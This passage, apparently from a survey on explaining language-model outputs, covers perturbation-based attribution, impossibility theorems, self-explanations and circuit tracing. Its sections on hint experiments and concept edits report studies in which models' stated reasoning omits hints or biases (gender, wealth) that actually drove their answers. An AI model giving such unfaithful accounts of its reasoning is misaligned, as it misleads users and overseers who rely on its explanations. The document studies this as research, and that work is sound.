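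Huang and Chan tested nine methods on five datasets. No method clearly won on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM had the highest average for comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead is not very convincing. For one model, its average was 0.520, against 0.517 for the next method and 0.499 for random scores. For the other, it led by 0.919 to 0.887, but it would have come fourth without BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions on which it scored 2.398. (Values can exceed 1 because removing some of the words can change the output more than blanking out all of them.) In another form of circular evaluation, the researchers chose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM on each dataset and model according to its results on these same measures, while most of the competing methods ran with default settings.

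On short sentences from film reviews, random scores had the highest comprehensiveness of all nine methods for one of the models. In the curves for those sentences, most methods beat random scores only when the target was at least about half of the text. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need many surrounding words to do the task, or that the methods may put the most important words in the wrong order.

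A separate experiment kept the attention weights from the original prompt while changing the embeddings, so the model couldn't shift its attention to other words when some were missing. Grad-ELLM's average for comprehensiveness then fell to seventh of nine on Llama but stayed first on Mistral. If a prompt states a fact twice, the two versions of the test could give quite different results, because a model with fixed attention can't shift to the second statement when the first disappears. The ordinary version is closer to what would happen if someone changed the prompt.

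Controlling the amount of retained text removes a source of bias and should be standard in tests of this kind. The inputs are still unnatural, as Huang and Chan acknowledge, because a prompt with some embeddings set to zero is unlike anything in the training data.

### Tests with a known answer

In all these tests, researchers damage the input and infer what mattered from how the model's output changes. They can avoid this by arranging in advance what the output will depend on.

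Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) did this for text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They added special tokens to some of the training texts and changed the labels to match the tokens. The label depended on a single token in the simplest case, and on a combination of tokens, for example their order, in harder cases. They trained BERT and an older type of network on these texts and confirmed that the models had learned to use the tokens as a shortcut. A faithful explanation should then give the added tokens the highest scores.

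Some of the most popular scoring methods did poorly even with the simplest shortcuts, and no method was best throughout. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommended repeating the test for each new combination of task and model. The test also measures only whether a method finds the shortcut. A method that can find a single deciding token may do worse on a response that depends a little on each of ten sentences.

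A shortcut of this kind requires training the model, but a researcher can also plant text in the prompt, such as the hidden instructions used in the ContextCite experiments or an invented fact. If the Friday notice gives the library's closing time as 6.17 and the model responds "At 6.17", it almost certainly took the time from the notice. An explanation that gives the notice a low score is then wrong, unless the prompt states the time somewhere else. This test needs no access to the model's internals, but a single planted fact is much easier to find than most of the influences on a long summary.

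In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) instead erased what the model had learned. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the explanations. An explanation of what a model has learned should change when that learning is erased. Some popular methods produced almost the same picture as before, largely because they highlighted the edges of objects, which are visible in the image whatever the classifier has learned.

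This check is most useful for methods that rely on gradients or attention. Leave-one-out would normally pass automatically, because its scores are differences between the model's outputs, which change when the weights are randomized. Passing proves little, since a program that produced new random scores for every model would also pass. Failing is more informative, because it shows that the explanation depends mainly on the input.

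A 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, cited by Madsen and colleagues, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into separate features. On two kinds of test, autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones. This raises doubts about the tests as well as the method, because a high score means little if a version that has learned nothing can also get it.

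### What the impossibility theorem rules out

SHAP and integrated gradients are popular partly because they satisfy attractive mathematical conditions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proved that two of these conditions, completeness and linearity, do not make the scores informative about how a model behaves near a given input. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

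The theorem concerns one feature, $j$, of an input $x$. Pick any number $\phi$ as its score and any function $g$ as a description of how the output should respond to small changes in that feature. If the class of possible models is rich enough, it contains a model $f$ for which every complete and linear method gives feature $j$ the score $\phi$, and for which

$$f(x') = g(x'_j) \quad \text{whenever } |x_j - x'_j| \le \delta_j$$

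where $\delta_j$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. So the score can be anything, whatever the model does nearby.

A model with a single input shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is 0 at the baseline input of 0, and 1 at the actual input of 1. Completeness then requires a score of 1. One such model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 1, so increasing the input a little would raise the output. Another's might climb to 1.2 at an input of 0.8 and then fall, passing through 1 at the actual input, so increasing the input a little would lower the output. Both models get the same score. Suppose a bank uses such scores to tell a rejected applicant whether to raise or lower a figure on the application. If the bank knows only the score and has to allow for every model in the class, the theorem implies that its advice can be no better than a guess.

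The theorem deals with small changes to numerical features, but deletion scores have a similar weakness. With two sentences, the Shapley value of A is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{A\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\bigr]$$

The second bracket is the effect of deleting A from the full prompt. If $\phi_A$ is 0.2, the second bracket could be 1 and the first −0.6, or the second could be −1 and the first 1.4. So on a scale that allows values this large, such as log probability, deleting a sentence could make the response more probable even if the sentence's Shapley value is positive.

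*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* shows that misleading models exist within a rich class, but not that the models people train are usually among them. Perturbation curves that beat random orders are evidence that scores carry information about particular models. The theorem also does not apply to leave-one-out, because that method is not complete, as its scores for repeated facts show. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying what one wants to know about the model and then running it repeatedly to find out. For example, someone who wants to know the effect of deleting a sentence can delete it and run the model again.

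*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result: separate scores can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues relies on complicated functions. *Sum-of-Parts* calls its conclusion bleaker, but it also proves a positive result for scores given to groups of features. This fits the book-club example, in which only a coefficient for the pair could show that the two sentences worked together.

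### Why methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give different rankings for the same response, and more than one ranking may be right because the methods may measure different things. For example, leave-one-out and the Shapley value score a repeated fact differently, and both are correct. Plain and contrastive scores can also legitimately differ, as can scores based on deletion and on masking, because they compare the prompt with different alternatives. In the experiments by Huang and Chan, methods that concentrated their scores on a few words tended to do better on sufficiency, while Grad-ELLM, which spreads its scores more widely, did better on comprehensiveness. A user who wants a short passage that supports the response may need a different method from a user who wants to find everything that influenced it.

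Explanations of different models can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Madsen and colleagues cite research in which models with nearly identical accuracy had contradictory explanations for the same input. They consider this a serious problem for explaining models after training, because another training run could have produced a model with a different explanation. It is a problem for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the task from one model, but less of a problem for someone who wants to know why a particular model gave a particular response, because the explanation can be correct for that model even if another model would have used other evidence.

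Disagreement between two sets of scores indicates an error when both are supposed to estimate the same quantity. If ContextCite gives the Friday notice a high score with one random set of deletions and a low score with another, it needs more runs. If two methods are meant to estimate the effect of deleting a sentence, and one predicts a large effect for the Friday notice while the other predicts none, running the model once without the notice will show which is closer.

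Explanations are harder to test when nobody has said what their scores are supposed to predict. If attention weights rank the Friday notice higher and gradients rank the holiday notice higher, neither ranking by itself predicts the result of any particular edit. The user can still compare the responses after deleting each notice separately and then both together. This takes only three runs, and the results will be more useful than either set of scores.

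## Can a language model explain its own outputs?

A user who wants to know why the library model responded "At six" can ask it. Depending on the request, the model may rank the notices by importance, write out reasons, or propose a change to the prompt that would have led to another answer. Each is a self-explanation, an account of an output written by the model that produced it. Self-explanations are easy to get and need no access to the model's internals. People tend to find them convincing, but as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out, nobody has a set of known correct explanations to compare them with.

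We can still check what a model's explanations of its own outputs imply by running the model again. If the model ranks the Friday notice as most important, deleting that notice should change the output more than deleting any other. If it writes that it relied on the notice, changing the notice should change the answer. If it proposes an edit that would change the answer, making that edit should produce the predicted change.

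A model's explanation of its own answer can fail by leaving out something that influenced the answer or by citing something that made no difference. Suppose the user's question included the words "I think it's six", and this remark alone produced the answer. If the model then cites only the Friday notice, its explanation makes both mistakes.

Both errors may occur because the model can't draw on the computation behind "At six" when it writes its reasons, and instead writes reasons that usually go with such an answer. Those reasons can still be right, since a stranger who read the prompt and the answer would probably guess that the Friday notice mattered. The model's explanations are therefore evidence that it can draw on that computation only if they are better than a stranger's.

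### Ranking the parts of the prompt

Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked two models to rank the parts of news articles by their importance to summaries the models had written. They labelled the parts with numbered tags and asked only for a list of tags, which made the task easier. They then compared these rankings with MExGen's. The table gives the area under the perturbation curve for the first 20% of tokens, where higher is better.

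| Dataset | Model | Scalarizer | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | Log probability | 18.9 | 19.0 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | BARTScore | 15.4 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/DM | Granite-3.3 | Log probability | 17.3 | 17.4 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/DM | Granite-3.3 | BARTScore | 11.9 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
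| CNN/DM | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 14.1 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

MExGen's scores did better than the models' own rankings in every row, except that leave-one-out only tied with DeepSeek-V3's ranking on CNN/DM. For Granite-3.3 8B, C-LIME's area was at least twice that of the model's own ranking with log probability, but only 24% to 34% larger with BARTScore. MExGen again has an advantage because it uses the same scalarizer as the test, and the models' own rankings do not.

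DeepSeek-V3 is a much larger open model, and its ranking of the CNN/DM articles came within 5% of C-LIME, which is a good result for a method that takes one query. On XSUM, however, C-LIME led DeepSeek by 21%, almost as much as it led Granite. The researchers couldn't reliably get log probabilities from DeepSeek, so we don't know whether its ranking would also have fallen far behind on that measure.

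Other tests of rankings have also given mixed results. In the WikiBio experiment, Gemma's own ranking beat LIME on the main measure, but Llama's did not. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested several kinds of self-explanation on classification tasks and found that their faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. A model whose rankings are reliable on one task may therefore not be reliable on another.

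### Planting a hint

Models can write their reasons before or after the answer. Only reasons written first, known as a chain of thought, can influence the answer, because they become part of the text from which the model predicts it. In a 2023 study, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer differed greatly between tasks. Asking for reasons can also change the answer that the user wanted to understand. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which requests for explanations made models less accurate.

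In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of the reasons models write for their answers. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. These cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention the cues. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes this reasoning as rationalising answers that came from superficial cues.

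In later versions of the test, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers for which the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Across six kinds of hint, the reasoning mentioned a hint the model had used only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When training increased the models'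 use of hints as a shortcut to reward, their reasoning mentioned the shortcut less than 2% of the time.

These rates are low, but older models without reasoning training did worse. In a similar test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

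### What counts as mentioning the hint

The largest of these experiments, Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Five kinds were written into the prompt, and these changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The sixth put the target answer first in the list of options and rarely had any effect. The models' rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to their size.

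Young measured the rates in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning and judged whether it depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases such as "professor said" and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The overall rate was 69.7% with the first method and 82.6% with the second, and the gap was much larger for some hints.

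| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude rated it as relying on him in only about half of the cases. For example, the reasoning might mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the same option entirely on scientific grounds, which discloses the hint but omits its effect. The rate of mentions is more relevant to monitoring reasoning for suspicious material, and the rate of reliance is more relevant to explaining why the model chose the answer.

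With Claude as the judge, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed. A single percentage for a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used.

In a rough word search, 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The prompt only told the models to select one answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so Young goes further than the evidence in describing this as the models suppressing what they had recognised. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

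Some answers may also have switched for reasons unrelated to the hint. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint. Suppose an irrelevant change to the prompt changes 6% of a model's answers, and a third of those happen to land on the hinted option, which is 2% of all runs. Hints appeared to change 20% of MiniMax-M2.5's answers, so one in ten of those switches would be accidental, and in those cases reasoning that didn't mention the hint would be correct. Young reduced this problem by turning off sampling, but could have measured it by adding an irrelevant sentence to the same questions. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues more generally that a single run is not enough to establish faithfulness, since both answers and explanations can vary between runs.

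All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, and helpful hints may give different results. He cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. The test also detects only whether the reasoning omits one planted influence. Mentioning the professor doesn't show that the other reasons given influenced the answer.

Similar failures occur without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, giving sensible reasons each time. At least one set of reasons then can't be what determined its answers in general. The study found that reasoning models were more faithful than others,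 but not entirely faithful.

### Changing one concept at a time

Hint experiments look for one influence that the researcher chose in advance. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, instead compare everything an explanation cites with everything that affects the answer. In their introductory example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

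To test this systematically, GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and writes versions of the question in which one concept has a different value or is missing. The causal effect of a concept $C$ is the average change in the model's answers:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \sum_{y} p_k(y)\,\ln\frac{p_k(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to the original question $x$, and $p_k(y)$ is its probability for the $k$-th of the $n$ edited versions. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the answers don't change. In the nursing example, swapping the genders changes the probabilities of the two candidates from 0.26 and 0.74 to 0.70 and 0.30, so the effect is

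$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$$

The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations, across the original and edited questions, in which the model presents the concept as an influence on its answer. For gender, the EE was zero. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question. A score of 1 means the model cites concepts in proportion to their effects, and a negative score means it tends to cite concepts with smaller effects more often.

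Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version of each question. Because there are few concepts per question, they used a statistical model that combines information from similar questions. One of their datasets contained ambiguous questions designed to reveal social bias. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is who is generally incompetent.

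| Concept | GPT-3.5, CE | GPT-3.5, EE | GPT-4o, CE | GPT-4o, EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations showed both invention and omission. They always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect, and never cited their wealth, which had a large effect. The correlation between GPT-4o's two columns is −0.5, but Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model pulls each question's score towards those of the other questions.

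The models sometimes omitted an influence other than prejudice. Both GPT models almost always answered that they couldn't determine who was incompetent, and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help, though the question was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered their safety training, and the models didn't mention this in their explanations.

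GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question, although its explanations almost never mentioned wealth either. A correlation can be high when the explanations mention the most influential concept but omit another important one. The score alone therefore doesn't reliably show whether an explanation omits something the user cares about, and Matton and colleagues rightly recommend checking which concepts are missing.

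On 30 of the social-bias questions, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, their scores were lower, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The scores are too uncertain to rank the models with confidence. GPT-4o's score on the medical questions, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.65.

One of the medical questions described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect (0.32), but they always mentioned her vital signs, whose effect was only 0.07. The vital signs may still have influenced the answer. Her collapse already suggests low blood pressure, so deleting them may have removed little information that the model couldn't get elsewhere. This is another case of duplicated facts, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge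 that their method can fail when concepts are related. Omitted influences are easier to establish than invented ones, since a large effect from changing one concept is direct evidence that the answer depended on it.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that tests like these measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. That is true, but a consistency test is enough to check which parts of the prompt an output depended on.

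### Proposing an edit

A model can also explain an answer by describing a change that would have reversed it. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. If asked what would have changed the prediction to low risk, it may answer that a blood pressure of 110 would have. The model writes this edit without testing it, whereas CELL runs the model on every edit it considers.

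Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such edits were valid and minimal. An edit is valid if the model gives the other answer when it receives the edited case in a new conversation, without its original prediction. It is minimal if no smaller edit would change the answer. Minimality is usually hard to check because there are too many possible edits, so the researchers used simple cases with two to four features, such as a person's age and education. They ran each model on every combination of features, up to 1,936 per task, which located the boundary between the two answers exactly.

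One study tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, on predictions of income, house prices and heart disease. When the models were asked only for a change that would reverse their prediction, their edits nearly always worked but were much larger than necessary. All of o3's edits worked. But when asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it gave the largest possible house, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That would reverse almost any prediction of a lower price, so it reveals very little about where the model's prediction changes. Only 2.9% of all edits in this condition were the smallest that would reverse the prediction.

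When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made edits that were too small. In the income task, the average share of valid edits fell from 97% to 36%. On average, 14.9% of edits were exactly minimal, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. These failures are more misleading than the oversized edits, because a patient who is told that a slightly lower blood pressure would have changed the prediction may work towards a target that would not change it.

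Mayne and colleagues considered whether the boundary was too unstable for the models to find. They reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B and found that 91.4% of its invalid edits failed with every wording. The problem also remained when they changed how they measured the size of an edit or how they asked for one. The models could reliably compare the sizes of edits. This suggests that the models have trouble predicting their own answers to cases they haven't seen, which is a form of lack of access. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

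### Predicting the model from its explanation

An incomplete explanation may still be useful. If a model writes that it predicted heart disease mainly because of the patient's age, a reader may correctly expect a different prediction for a younger patient, even if the explanation leaves out cholesterol, which also played a part.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this benefit for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question about one case, such as a patient or an employee, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar cases came from the same real datasets and differed in at most two features, so they were more natural than prompts with deleted or random words. The researchers report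 the normalised simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

where $a$ is the predictors' accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, so the gain is 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or normalised gains of 11% to 37%. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a model that sometimes answers the same question differently can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain was 35.6%, well below the 77.8% that a predictor would have reached if it always knew the model's most likely answer.

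The gain varied widely by topic. It was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about a self-driving car. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that when the numbers are equal, it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle can't account for both choices, and the explanation had not mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

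Mayne and colleagues also argue that hint experiments will become uninformative, because better models are less likely to follow misleading hints. That may already be true of some commercial models. But in Young's experiment, hints changed 20% to 45% of answers on average, depending on the model, so the test is still informative for open models.

In their June 2026 test of simulatability, Hong and Roth also compared MExGen's top sentences with self-explanations. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

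| Explanation | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence according to MExGen | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Reasoning written before the answer helped most, and reasons written afterwards helped least. But like MExGen's top sentence, the reasoning may have helped partly by providing information about the paragraph, so it wasn't necessarily the most faithful explanation. In one published example, the question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning states that the paragraph doesn't mention such an office. A predictor could get the right result from that sentence alone.

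Hong and Roth tested how much of the benefit was specific to the model by using one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama-3's reasoning raised the share of correct predictions by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, compared with 24.0 for Llama-3 itself. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and less from information about the model.

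### Does a model know more about itself than an observer does?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues looked for evidence of self-knowledge in a similar way. They replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. If a model has some access to its own processing, its own explanation should help predict its behaviour better than the substitute does. The table gives the normalised gains.

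| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and the differences were statistically significant. But the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of it is available to an outsider who sees the question and the answer.

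The researchers attribute the remaining difference to privileged self-knowledge. For models that reason before they answer, some of it could come from the reasoning text, which they can read when they write the explanation. The Gemma 3 models don't produce such reasoning, and their advantage was the smallest, although still significant. Even that advantage could arise without access to the computation behind a particular answer. If one model generally gives more weight to blood pressure and another to age, in both their explanations and their predictions, each model's explanations would be better for predicting its own answers.

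This would also fit the results for proposed edits. A model may correctly write that older patients are at higher risk without being able to identify the age at which its prediction would change. A general tendency is often enough to predict whether a similar patient will get the same answer, but not to find the smallest change that would reverse the answer.

### Training models to explain themselves

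If models don't explain themselves well by default, training might help, but nobody has correct explanations to train them on. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) made substitutes. They used leave-one-out, masking words rather than deleting them, to find the word in each text that most influenced the model's label. They turned that word into an explanation in one of three styles: naming the word, masking it in the text, or replacing it with a word that should reverse the label. They then trained the model on 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with ordinary instructions so that it kept its other abilities.

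An explanation passed the test if acting on it changed the model's label. The models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, derive from Llama 2 and were already old when the study appeared in December 2025. The table shows the 13B model's pass rates before and after training.

| Style | Sentiment of posts | Inference between sentences | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
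| Masking a word | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Replacing a word | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both models, the pass rate rose in 15 of 18 comparisons. Training on the correct labels instead of the explanations helped little and often lowered the pass rate, so the improvement didn't come from extra practice at classification.

The rates for naming a word are low partly because many texts have no single word whose removal would change the label, so every one-word explanation of them fails. With only two labels, if masking any single word would change the label, masking the word with the largest effect will. For the 13B model, explanations built from these words passed 30.4% of the time in a sample of posts, so that is roughly the highest rate possible. The trained model achieved most of that maximum, passing 25.5% of the time on other posts.

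The improvement only partly carried over to new situations. A model trained to name the important words in posts also improved at this on tasks it hadn't trained on, by 7.2 percentage points for inference and 4.4 for news. Models trained to mask or replace words had trouble with new tasks. But training in one style often helped with the others. For example, a model trained only to name important words in posts also got better at masking and replacing them.

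Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had only learned a trick for passing the test. After training on posts, the 13B model named words such as "hate" and "love" for sentiment, but words such as "Iraq" and "Google" for news topics, which suggests that it hadn't memorised a fixed list. But someone who knew nothing about the model would probably choose the same words if asked to pick the most important one. Researchers could test whether the model had learned about itself, or only which words usually matter, by training it on the words that influenced a different model. If that worked equally well, the original training would not have improved the model's access to its own processing.

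## What does the model's internal computation add?

Scoring the words in a prompt shows which ones an output depended on, but not what the model did with them. Suppose two programs both answer "95" when asked for 36 + 59. The first uses the method taught in school. It adds 6 + 9 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and adds 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9. The second estimates that the sum is about 92 and separately works out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it must end in 5. It then picks 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

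The second procedure works whenever the estimate is off by less than five, so the two programs can agree on every sum. If they also respond identically to damaged prompts such as "36 +", then $v(S)$ is the same for both, whichever units we delete. Leave-one-out, LIME and the Shapley value use only $v(S)$, so they give both programs identical scores. Identical predictions therefore don't imply identical reasoning, although Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that they do.

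The difference matters when something goes wrong, because a fault in carrying affects only sums that need a carry, while a bad estimate can affect any sum.

### Copying an internal state from one run to another

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, its internal state there, which the next layer updates. Activation patching copies one of these states from one run of the model into another, to see how much of the output it accounts for. For the library's Friday notice, it would work like this:

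1. Run the model on the prompt with "six" in the notice and save all the internal states. Record the logit difference between target and foil, $D = z_{\text{six}} - z_{\text{eight}}$. Suppose it is 3.
2. Run the model on the same prompt with "eight" in the notice. Suppose $D$ is now −2.
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the state at one token and one layer with the state saved from the first run. Let the model finish, and suppose $D$ is 2.
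4. Calculate the share of the difference that the copied state restored:

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{second}}}{D_{\text{first}} - D_{\text{second}}} = \frac{2-(-2)}{3-(-2)} = 0.8$$

5. Repeat for other tokens and layers.

Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the word "six" or "eight", so copying the state at that word restores the whole difference. After the last layer, only the state at the final token affects the next word. The layers where the effect shifts from that word to the final token show roughly where in the computation the model fetches the time from the notice, which deleting the notice could not show.

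With 50 tokens and 30 layers, a complete map takes 1,500 runs. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) says that automated searches based on patching, or on faster approximations of it, are often slow or inexact. Patching also copies everything in a state at once, so it can show that the state at the final token matters without showing what that state represents.

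### A graph of features

To find out what a state represents, researchers have to break it into parts. Single neurons are poor choices for these parts because most respond to several unrelated things. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) instead used transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate part of a model with units that are easier to interpret. Two companion papers from Anthropic built on this work in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) set out a method for drawing feature-level attribution graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

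The method starts with a replacement model. Language models contain attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. The replacement model keeps the attention layers and substitutes features for the MLPs. If $x^\ell$ is the internal state at layer $\ell$, the activations $a^\ell$ of the features and their prediction $\hat y^\ell$ of the MLP's output are

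$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where the $W$s are learned weights and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the gap between $\hat y^\ell$ and the real output, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

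The features do not reproduce the MLPs exactly. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original model only half the time, on prompts that left out the easiest predictions. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add an error term wherever the features' prediction differs from the real value, and fix the attention weights at the original model's values. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, but because the error terms guarantee this, it is not evidence that the features are right.

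With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

so a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the input of $t$. Error terms have edges leading out of them but none leading in, because the method can't trace where they came from. A program adds up the influence along all paths, much as CAGE does for sentences, and removes the least influential nodes. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes at a cost of 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then label the remaining features, mainly by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

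In one example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Scores on the prompt would probably be high for "capital" and "Dallas" whether the model had memorised the sentence or worked out the state first. The graph contains a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

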